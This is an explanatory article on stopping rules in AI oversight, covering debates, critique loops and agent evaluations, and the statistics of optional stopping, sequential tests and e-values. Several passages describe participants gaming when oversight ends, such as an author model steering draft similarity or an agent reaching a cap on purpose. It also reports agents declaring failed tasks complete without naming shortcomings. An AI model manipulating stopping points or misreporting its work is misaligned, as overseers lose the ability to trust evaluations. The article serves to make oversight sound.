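# Optional stopping and manipulation of when an AI oversight process ends

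## How AI oversight processes end

An AI oversight process is a procedure in which a person or a model judges an AI system's answer, work or behaviour. Examples include debates between AI systems, critique loops in which one model comments on another's drafts, and evaluations of AI agents on test tasks. Every such process needs a stopping rule, which determines whether to stop or continue. The simplest rule fixes the length in advance. Under many newer rules, someone looks at the results before deciding whether to continue, which statisticians call optional stopping.

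Optional stopping saves effort, but it also gives the people and models involved an incentive to influence when the process ends, and sometimes the ability to do so. The overseer sets the rules of the process and acts on its result. The judge, a person or a model, scores the evidence during the process. The participants are the debaters, authors, critics, tested agents and developers whose conduct can affect the result. One party can hold two of these roles, as when a company evaluates its own model before release.

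### Three processes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and that a human, who may know much less than either, decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran such debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In one, the debaters disagree about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or amounted to exploratory research. Each debater has three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate. The judge's opinion partway through cannot change the debate's length.

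*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives an example of a critique loop, in which an author model writes an answer from a few retrieved passages, a critic model comments, and the author model revises. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. A judge model scored the quality of the four successive drafts at 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62 out of 1. By the fourth draft, the meaning of the text had almost stopped changing, and the loop ended after that round. With a fixed limit, it would have run for six rounds.

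The third process tests an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for testing software published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a cybersecurity exercise as its example. The agent works on a Linux machine and must find a hidden string of text, called the flag. It issues commands one at a time and reads the output of each, until it calls a function named "submit" with its answer. The evaluator can allow several submissions, so that the agent goes back to work after a wrong one. An evaluation consists of many such runs, often with several repetitions of each task, so there are two stopping points to decide: when each run stops, and when the evaluator has seen enough runs.

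### Kinds of ending, and who triggers them

These processes can end in seven ways, and most real systems combine two or more of them.

| Ending | The process stops when | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | a preset number of rounds or trials is complete | the overseer, before any evidence exists |
| Judge's confidence | the judge is sure enough of a verdict | the judge, in response to what the participants show |
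| Agreement | all participants give the same answer | the participants jointly |
| Stability | drafts, answers or scores have stopped changing | whoever produces the successive versions |
| Declaration | a participant reports that the work is done, or concedes | that participant |
| Precision | the estimate of performance is exact enough | the overseer's software, from the pattern of results |
| Cap | rounds, time, tokens or money run out | the overseer's limit, though a slow participant can run into it on purpose |

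The overseer chooses both a fixed length and a cap beforehand, but a cap ends the process only if some other rule hasn't already ended it. Systems differ in how they treat a process that reaches its cap. AISI's *Setting Limits* lists caps on time, messages, turns, cost and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). AISI's software still scores a run that hits one of these caps, nearly always as incorrect. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, labels debates that reach the cap separately, to distinguish them from debates that reached a verdict. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes five labels for how the loops that run coding agents end: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted. A loop that exhausts its budget is never counted as a success.

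When a debate ends once confidence is high enough, the judge often decides alone when to stop. This is true in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), which instructs a model judge to continue or vote at each turn, and to finish in as few rounds as accuracy allows. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) settles on three rounds partly because human judges in earlier work tended to end debates too soon.

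A debate can end without a decision from the judge if the agents agree. In one design in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a unanimous answer ends the debate, and the judge never evaluates it. This is risky because agents can persuade each other of a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that 23.9% of cases that began in disagreement ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

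The nearest equivalent in critique loops is to stop when the drafts stabilize. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for revising telescope proposals, stops after three rounds, or earlier if two consecutive drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and the score has risen by less than one point. An author model can directly control the similarity by changing little between drafts.

Many agent runs end when the agent declares that it has finished. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of robot manipulation tasks, the agent ended 72, 63 and 54 of 75 attempts under three set-ups by calling "done". The same pattern appears in longer work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of software tasks, with two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of the failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named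 no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agents therefore chose to end most of the failed steps, although these figures give no evidence that they intended to mislead. In a critique loop, the critic usually declares the work finished, and the critic may be the same model that wrote the answer. In *Double-Checker* (2025), a single model revises its answer until its own critique calls the answer correct or it reaches a set limit.

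An evaluation can end once its results are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true performance with a stated probability. Testing stops when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. No participant announces the end under this rule, but testing will generally end sooner for an agent whose results vary little.

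### Errors, odds and the judge who stops at 95%

The null hypothesis is the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. In oversight, the natural choice is the cautious assumption that the answer is wrong or the system does not meet the standard. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) adopts this null hypothesis for loops in which a generator keeps proposing solutions and a verifier that takes little compute checks them. A false acceptance occurs when the process accepts an answer or a system although the null hypothesis is true, and the false acceptance rate is the probability of that error. A false rejection occurs when the process rejects a right answer or a system that meets the standard. A null participant is one whose claim is false or whose system does not meet the standard, and who can therefore win only through a false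 acceptance.

False acceptances and false rejections rarely do equal harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) considers verdicts used as training rewards. The model learns from a false acceptance that flawed reasoning is good enough, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

A judge's prior probability for an answer is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior probability is the one after it. Both are easier to handle as odds, the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so that 75% becomes 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures what a piece of evidence is worth: it is how many times more probable that evidence is if the answer is right than if the answer is wrong. Combining the three takes one multiplication:

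posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A judge might hear a debate between answers A and B, exactly one of which is right. The judge starts at even odds (1 to 1) and stops as soon as either answer reaches 95%, which is odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If the first round's arguments are three times as probable when A is right as when B is right, the odds on A become 3 to 1 (75%). A second round of the same strength brings them to 9 to 1 (90%) and a third to 27 to 1 (96.4%), so the judge stops after three rounds and accepts A. If the second round had instead favoured B by the same factor, the odds would have returned to even. The number of rounds needed also depends on the starting odds. A judge who initially gave A a 10% chance (1 to 9) would be at 3 to 1 after the same three rounds and would continue. Many systems add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, so the limit of 19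 appears as log 19, about 2.94. Morandi's debates use this limit and rely on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

The 95% figure is accurate only if the ratios behind it are accurate. A judge who overrates fluent arguments will reach odds of 19 to 1 on evidence that supports much lower odds. The remaining 5% is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, which is different from the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. The two can differ widely. If nine answers in ten are wrong, and a process accepts 5% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones, then almost a third of the answers it accepts are wrong.

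Real signals can also have likelihood ratios well below three. In the coding runs of Zeng and colleagues, agents declared the work complete without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed. The likelihood ratio of this declaration is 0.73/0.52, or about 1.4. Since 35% of all steps passed, the declaration raises the probability of success from 35% to about 43%, which matches the reported failure rate of 57% for these steps. Starting from even odds, reaching 19 to 1 would take nine independent signals of this strength, and nine declarations by the same agent would not be independent.

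### Saving effort, biased stopping and strategic influence

The main argument for adaptive endings is that they use resources more efficiently. Shrivastava observes that with a fixed number of rounds, the loop keeps running on easy questions after finding a good answer in a round or two, and can stop on hard ones before the answer is ready. AISI's *Optimal stopping* raises the same problem for evaluations, some of which now need hundreds of millions of tokens. If the sample size is chosen in advance, the evaluator keeps testing where the result is already clear and may have no budget left for cases that are still uncertain.

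Stopping early for this reason can be harmless. On 60 test questions, a rule based only on whether the text was still changing saved Shrivastava 38% of the tokens that a six-round limit would have used. Quality did not detectably fall, although the scoring was too noisy to rule out a small loss. In AISI's tests, Optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and left the score estimates essentially unchanged, though an evaluation that planned fewer trials would save less. Shrivastava generated the drafts for each question once and then applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so the author model had no opportunity to adapt to a rule and exploit it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about efficiency, but it did not test manipulation.

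Biased stopping is a fault of the overseer. Suppose the overseer of the debate between A and B wants A to win, checks the judge's odds after every round, ends the debate when A is ahead and orders another round when A is behind. A will win more often than it should, even if the debaters argue as they otherwise would and the judge gives honest odds every round. An overseer acting in good faith can also cause problems. The method of Wang and colleagues produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, at any round the overseer picks in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that an overseer who instead stops at the first round with a single candidate left can no longer count on that guarantee.

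Strategic influence comes from a participant and can succeed even when the overseer has no preference. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge might already feel sure that Bob is right. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to settle the debate for Alaska, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops when 95% confident could have ended this debate at any of three points, and each time the winner would have been whoever had just spoken. The original proposal therefore has the debate run until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than until the judge feels certain.

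This can happen without any participant planning it. The generators that Hegazy and colleagues study receive the verifier's response to each failed proposal and can fit the next one to it. The loop stops at the first proposal that passes, so a longer search gives wrong proposals more chances to pass, even if the verifier is reliable on any single proposal.

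## Calculating how much repeated checking raises the error rate

An ordinary significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In a 5% test, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. An evaluator who tests once, on a sample whose size did not depend on the results, will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises that error rate. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this "peeking" and warns that it invalidates the usual reading of p-values and confidence intervals in evaluations of AI models.

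### Why each check adds error

A system that is no better than the standard will still score above it during some stretches of testing and below it during others. Repeated checks give the system more chances to pass by luck than a single test would, because a significant result in its favour ends the process and becomes the verdict, while a disappointing one only leads to another batch. When the system does pass by luck, the evaluators never collect the later data that would have pulled its score back down.

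If five checks used five separate samples, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice each check reuses all the earlier data, so the checks tend to succeed or fail together and the increase is smaller. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published tables of its size in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the following figures for two equally good treatments, compared at regular intervals with a 5% test:

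| Number of checks | Probability of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These tests are two-sided, so a significant difference in either direction counts. An overseer who accepts a system only when the difference is in its favour would err about half as often, or roughly 7% of the time after five checks. But a single check of that kind would be wrong only 2.5% of the time, so the error rate still nearly triples.

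With unlimited checks, a false positive becomes certain. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold since an earlier check, the earlier data make up only 1% of it, so the new result is almost independent of the old one and still has close to a 5% chance of being significant. Someone who keeps checking forever gets an unlimited number of these nearly independent chances, and one of them eventually produces a significant result. This can take a very long time, and almost half of the comparisons still have no significant result after 1,000 checks.

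The error rate depends on more than the number of checks. A blog post, Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), simulated one of the 1969 tables, in which each observation is a success or a failure with equal probability and the test follows every observation. With a 5% test, 17% of the simulated runs had given a false positive by about 50 observations, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. These rates are lower than Pocock's for the same number of checks, partly because the first five observations can't give a significant result even if they all agree. With a stricter test, at a nominal 1%, the error rate by 100 observations was lower, at 5.6%, but still above the nominal rate.

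The false positive rate also depends on when a researcher tests. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments that compare two groups with no real difference. In the mildest case, a researcher tests after 20 observations per group and, if the result is not significant, adds 10 more per group and tests again. The second test raises the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. A researcher who starts at 10 per group, tests after every further observation per group and gives up at 50 finds a false effect 22.1% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additional observations lowers this to 12.7%, and also waiting until 20 per group for the first test lowers it to 10.4%, which is still above 5%.

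When Simmons and colleagues combined early stopping with a choice between outcome measures, an optional adjustment for gender and the freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions, the false positive rate reached 61%. They used similar flexibility in a real experiment to get a statistically significant result that had to be false, namely that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

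### How often people stop on a good result

Stopping on a favourable result is a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting a study or its analysis until the p-value is low enough. Many researchers admit to it. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec sent an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at US universities, and 36% responded. Among respondents given an incentive to be truthful, a larger donation to charity, 58.0% said they had decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance, and 22.5% said they had stopped early because they had found the result they were looking for. Without the incentive, the figures were 55.9% and 15.6%. Those who admitted either practice mostly considered it defensible, so they probably did not think of themselves as cheating.

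In a survey of 1970s cancer trials that Pocock describes, researchers had examined the results partway through 33 of 40 trials. Of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note by McPherson with explaining to doctors that ten checks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Regulators in the US and Europe now endorse designs that plan for repeated checks.

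The evidence from business is divided. In an A/B test, a company shows different users two versions of something, such as a web page, and compares their responses. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues studied 2,101 of these tests on a platform that displayed the significance level every day. They estimate that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. About three quarters of the effects were zero, so many apparent successes would have been false even without improper stopping. In the affected experiments, improper stopping raised the share of discoveries that were false from 33% to 40%.

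Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found essentially no p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms, and simulations indicated that their methods would have detected even a modest amount. They suggest that firms learn from experience and have an economic reason to want the right answer. But the companies in the earlier data presumably also lost money on false discoveries, so incentives alone can't explain the difference. Software may explain part of it, since the earlier data came from the platform Optimizely before it added safeguards against such mistakes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics*. An overseer should therefore expect the risk of p-hacking to vary with the setting. It is likely to be higher where whoever decides when to stop benefits from a pass and someone else is harmed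 by a mistake.

The same problem occurs when a model does the analysis. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had eleven language models analyse experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. Each model spent ten rounds trying different statistical adjustments on the full data, seeing the p-value of each, and then reported a result. Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of the reports contained a false positive. When the models had to fix each round's adjustment before seeing that round's data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. The models varied the analysis rather than the sample size, but the error arose in the same way, from repeated attempts judged on the same outcomes.

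### Scores that are too high

Stopping once the score is high enough also biases the estimate upward, because the process tends to end when chance has raised the score above its true value. This happens even when the system is good and accepting it is correct.

Clinical trials supply the most direct evidence. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that did not stop early. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, a stopped trial would typically have reported a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest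 in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

That comparison probably overstates the bias. Trials entered the stopped group because of their results, so the remaining group lacks some of the trials in which chance favoured the treatment. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85, a smaller but still substantial exaggeration.

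A simulation avoids this difficulty because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, each with one interim check, and selected the 4.7% that crossed the threshold for stopping early. In these trials, the median true reduction in risk was 38.6%, and the median observed reduction was 54.8%. The typical overstatement was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points in trials that ran to their planned end and found a significant benefit, and 2.3 points in much larger trials that stopped early. The overstatement depended mainly on the amount of data. Keeping it below five points took about 250 events, whether or not the trial stopped early.

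These simulated trials already used a strict threshold to control the false positive rate, and varying its strictness within the usual range barely changed the overstatement. A corrected threshold can therefore fix the error rate but leave the estimate too high. The size of the overstatement depends on when the process stops. *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (Freidlin and Korn, 2009) found a negligible effect on estimates when an adequately large trial with a well-designed plan stopped after collecting at least half of its data. *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials* (Hughes and Pocock, 1988) likewise found that the bias was small under planned designs but dramatic when investigators simply monitored for significance. The most dangerous case is an unplanned look at very little data, which, according to the trial-reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation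 and elaboration*, carries a high risk of catching the results at a random extreme.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose that an AI agent must pass more than half of a certain class of tasks to be fit for use. The agent's true pass rate is exactly half, so it should fail. The evaluator runs 20 tasks at a time, up to 100. After each batch, the evaluator applies a one-sided 5% test of whether the pass rate is above half, and accepts the agent at the first significant result. An agent that has not succeeded by 100 tasks is rejected. If the tasks are independent, the binomial distribution gives exact results:

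| Tasks so far | Passes needed | False acceptance rate so far | Average score if accepted at this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 77% |
| 40 | 26 | 5.1% | 67% |
| 60 | 37 | 7.4% | 63% |
| 80 | 48 | 9.1% | 61% |
| 100 | 59 | 10.3% | 60% |

A single test after 100 tasks would accept this agent 4.4% of the time. The rate is below 5% because the number of passes must be a whole number. With five checks, the rate more than doubles to 10.3%, and half of these false acceptances occur within the first 40 tasks.

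The average score at acceptance is 66%, for an agent whose true pass rate is 50%. Early stopping causes only part of this gap. If the evaluator checked the score only once, after 100 tasks, the rare agents accepted by luck would still have an average score of 61%. An evaluator who needs an accurate score as well as a verdict can choose a number of new tasks in advance, run them after acceptance, and report only the score on those tasks.

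### Testing a rule on cases known to be bad

Few real stopping rules match a published table. An evaluator may skip a check, extend the cap after a near miss or combine two stopping conditions, and each of these changes the error rate. Simulation can handle all these variations, because it only requires applying the rule many times to cases that should fail and counting how often they pass.

1. Write the rule as a program, including the time of the first check, the interval between checks, the threshold, the cap and what happens when the process reaches the cap. Include the exceptions that people make in practice, such as an extra batch when the result is close.
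2. Assemble the bad cases. For tasks with a pass or fail result, generate random results at a pass rate exactly equal to the bar, since a weaker system would get through less often. For debates and critique loops, use recorded runs on questions where the answer under review is known to be wrong. The recordings must continue past the point where the rule would have stopped them.
3. Preserve the connections between results. Ten variants of one task may all pass or fail together, and a simulation that treats them as independent will usually give too low an error rate. Drawing whole groups of related tasks at random keeps this pattern.
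4. Run the rule on each case and divide the number of acceptances by the number of cases. With 10,000 simulated runs and a true rate of 10%, the estimate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points. Recorded cases are scarcer and give weaker assurance: if the rule accepts none of 200 independent cases, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.
5. Record the score at each acceptance and compare it with the true score, to measure the overstatement.
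6. If the false acceptance rate is too high, make the first check later, check less often or use a corrected threshold, and run the simulation again. Then apply the rule to systems that meet the standard, to find out how many of those it now rejects.

If participants can learn the stopping rule, the calculated error rate is best treated as a minimum, because random draws and old recordings don't adapt to the rule.

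## Choosing a measure of evidence that stays valid at any stopping point

An overseer can check the results repeatedly and still keep the false acceptance rate at its stated level, but each check then needs stronger evidence than a single test would. The amount of extra evidence depends on what the overseer can settle before the process begins, such as the times of the checks, the longest the process may run, or the pass rate that a good system should reach. A method is called anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds under any stopping rule. Such a method requires the least planning but usually needs more data.

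### Planned checks with stricter thresholds

The correction closest to ordinary practice keeps the usual significance test but lowers the p-value at which the evaluator may stop. Clinical trials commonly use one of two sets of thresholds. For five equally spaced checks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, they are:

| Check | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
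| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

An overseer who accepts a system only when the difference is in its favour has a false acceptance rate of about 2.5% with either set.

Pocock's threshold is the same at every check, so the process can stop early on moderately strong evidence. However, a p-value of 0.03 at the last check fails, though it would pass an ordinary test. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds permit an early stop only on overwhelming evidence and leave the last check almost as lenient as a single test. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, an evaluator using Pocock's threshold at five checks must plan for about 20% more data than a fixed-length test needs, compared with about 3% more for the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are usually the better choice for oversight, because accepting a system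 on very little data also tends to exaggerate its score. Pocock's threshold suits expensive trials in which a good system is likely to score far above the required level.

Both sets fix the number of checks in advance. Error spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, lets the evaluator move or add checks. The evaluator decides how much of the 5% to use up by each stage of data collection, for example one percentage point for each fifth of the planned data. A first check after a fifth of the data then has a threshold of 0.01, and a later first check can use more of the 5%. Software calculates each subsequent threshold from the earlier ones.

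The evaluator must not move a check because of the results, and still has to plan the total amount of data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) identifies this dependence on a planned final sample size as a main difference from anytime-valid methods. If an evaluator departs from the plan by running another 50 tasks after a near miss at the fifth check, the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

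### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) requires the evaluator to state two exact hypotheses rather than a schedule of checks. For example, the null hypothesis might be that an agent passes 50% of tasks, and the alternative that it passes 70%. After every task, the evaluator multiplies a running product by the likelihood ratio of the result. The evaluator accepts the agent when the product reaches an upper limit A and rejects it when the product falls to a lower limit B.

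The limits follow from the error rates that the evaluator will tolerate. Let a be the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. In every sequence of results that ends in acceptance, the product is at least A, so the sequence is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The same must then hold for all these sequences added together. Their total probability is 1 − b under the alternative and a under the null hypothesis, so 1 − b is at least A × a. The test is certain to end eventually, so all remaining sequences end in rejection. Each of them is at most B times as probable under the alternative, so b is at most B × (1 − a). If the product always landed exactly on a limit, both relations would be equalities, and taking logarithms would give:

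upper limit: log A = log((1 − b)/a)

lower limit: log B = log(b/(1 − a))

Wald's limits are approximate because the final result usually moves the product slightly past the limit. By the same argument, however, the actual false acceptance rate cannot exceed a/(1 − b).

With a = b = 0.05, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B is 1/19, so their logarithms are 2.94 and −2.94. The false acceptance rate is at most 5.3%. In the example, a pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which adds 0.336 to its logarithm. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which subtracts 0.511 from the logarithm. The evaluator would accept an agent after nine passes in a row and reject one after six failures in a row. After 20 tasks, the evaluator accepts an agent with at least 16 passes, rejects one with at most 8, and otherwise continues testing.

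If the true pass rate is 50% or 70%, this test uses between 30 and 35 tasks on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 65. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates no higher than its own, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and the result applies only when one of the two hypotheses is exactly right.

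An agent with a true pass rate of 60% matches neither hypothesis, so its results don't systematically raise or lower the product. The test therefore takes more than 50 tasks on average and accepts the agent about half the time. Individual runs have no maximum length, but an overseer can set one and reject any agent whose run reaches it. This cannot increase false acceptances, but it will reject some good agents.

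The upper limit of 19 is also valid only if the evaluator stops at the lower one. An evaluator who continues past the lower limit, hoping the agent will recover, gives a bad agent extra chances to reach the upper one. To allow for this, the upper limit must be 20, by an argument that comes from gambling.

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. The gambler can change the size of the bets or stop at any moment, but cannot borrow. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the null hypothesis.

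*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes a single bet of this kind as a ticket that costs $1 and pays an amount E, which depends on the data and is never negative. If the expected payment is at most $1 whenever the null hypothesis is true, E is an e-value. A gambler who puts all the proceeds of each ticket into the next multiplies the e-values together. The running product is an e-process, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time.

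For pass/fail data, the gambler chooses a pass rate q to bet on. If the null hypothesis gives a pass rate of p, then, in the formula of Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, a pass multiplies the money by q/p and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). With a bar of 50% and a bet on 70%, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, the same as in the SPRT. An agent exactly at the bar gives an average factor of 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, and a weaker agent gives less than 1. A promising agent might produce the following record:

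| Tasks so far | Passes | Failures | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | $2.30 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | $5.31 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | $20.41 |

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This result is known as Ville's inequality. An evaluator who accepts an agent as soon as the money reaches $20 will therefore accept a bad agent at most 5% of the time, even if the evaluator checks after every task and sets no limit on the number of tasks.

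To prove this, suppose the gambler leaves as soon as the money reaches k, or after n rounds if it hasn't. Leaving early cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the gambler leaves with at most $1 on average. The gambler has at least k in the cases that reached k, and at least zero in all others. The average is therefore at least k times the probability of reaching k within n rounds, so that probability is at most 1/k. This holds for every n, and hence for an unlimited game. The ban on borrowing is essential, because a gambler with endless credit could double the stake after each loss until a win came, and would be certain to end ahead.

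If the evaluator in the table had run out of money for testing after ten tasks, the e-value of 5.31 would still be valid evidence, though too weak to accept the agent at the 5% level. A second evaluator could start from 5.31 instead of 1, run new tasks and accept the agent after four straight passes. With ordinary p-values, running a second study because the first looked promising would invalidate the combined result.

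The money can also fall. If it reaches $20 and later drops to $3, the acceptance at $20 stands, because Ville's inequality covers the whole history, but the e-value that another evaluator may build on is $3. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) shows that a limit on the probability of ever being wrong also covers a moment that someone picks in hindsight, while a limit on the average value at every stopping time does not. A developer who shows an overseer only the highest point of the record therefore can't push the false acceptance rate of the $20 rule above 5%, but has inflated the e-value.

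A poorly chosen bet is still valid but takes longer to reach a result. If the agent's true pass rate is 70%, a bet on 70% needs roughly 36 tasks to reach $20. If the true rate is 60%, the same bet makes no progress, even though the agent is above the bar, while a bet on 60% would reach $20 in about 150 tasks. An evaluator who is unsure can split the starting dollar evenly between the two bets, which together always earn at least half of what the better one would have earned alone. The evaluator can also adjust the bet after every task based on earlier results. Betting everything on a pass is dangerous because one failure would reduce the money to zero, and no later success could restore it.

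An evaluator must place each bet before seeing its result. Ramdas and Grünwald's group uses the term "e-hacking" for trying many betting strategies on data already collected and reporting the most profitable one. E-values let an evaluator stop for any reason, but they don't protect against e-hacking.

### Estimates that stay valid

An overseer who needs an estimate of a pass rate as well as a verdict can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a stated probability, such as 95%, that every interval contains the true value. The overseer can construct one by running a separate betting game against each possible pass rate, with a gambler who starts with $1. After each task, the interval consists of the pass rates for which the gambler has never reached $20. By Ville's inequality, the gambler betting against the true pass rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20,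 so the true pass rate has at least a 95% chance of staying in the interval forever.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval makes this promise for only one sample size, which the evaluator must choose without seeing the results. Ramdas and Ruf's group gives a formula for a confidence sequence for the average of normally distributed measurements. With a standard deviation of 1, the interval after t measurements extends this far on either side of the observed average:

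√[(1 + 1/t) × log((t + 1)/0.0025) / t]

After 100 measurements this comes to 0.33, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval. Reducing it to 0.20 takes about 306 measurements, three times as many. The ratio between the widths grows slowly, from 1.7 at 100 measurements to 2.0 at 10,000. Other anytime-valid intervals are typically 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary ones.

### What the freedom to stop costs

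For a verdict, staying valid at any stopping point lowers power, the probability of detecting a real effect. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with at most 100 observations and a true average 0.3 standard deviations above zero. An ordinary 5% test after all the observations detects the effect 91% of the time. A sequential test based on likelihood ratios detects it by then only 79% of the time, even if the evaluator knew the exact size of the effect beforehand, and only 47% of the time if the evaluator has to estimate the effect along the way.

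Koning and van Meer then prove that an evaluator with a planned end can avoid this loss. They start with any valid fixed-length test. At each point before the end, the evaluator calculates the probability that the test will finally reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. This running probability starts at the test's error rate. Under the null hypothesis, its average future value always equals its present value, so it is anytime-valid. At the planned end, it becomes 1 if the original test rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it does not.

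In the 100-task evaluation from the previous section, for example, the single test at the end requires at least 59 passes, and the running probability starts at that test's error rate of 4.4%. If the agent has 40 passes after 60 tasks, it needs 19 more from the remaining 40. An agent exactly at the 50% bar would achieve that 68% of the time, so the running probability is 68%. If the agent has 52 passes after 80 tasks, it needs only 7 more from the last 20, and the running probability is 94%.

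A value of 68% doesn't by itself permit the evaluator to accept the agent. But if testing must stop there, a second evaluator can run a new test on new tasks with 68% in place of the usual 5% error rate, and the two stages together still have an error rate of at most 4.4%. For an early decision without a second test, Koning and van Meer point to a rule from 1982, under which the evaluator accepts once the running probability passes a chosen level. The error rate is then at most the original rate divided by that level. With a level of 90%, the limit is 4.4%/0.9, or 4.9%, and the agent with 52 passes after 80 tasks qualifies.

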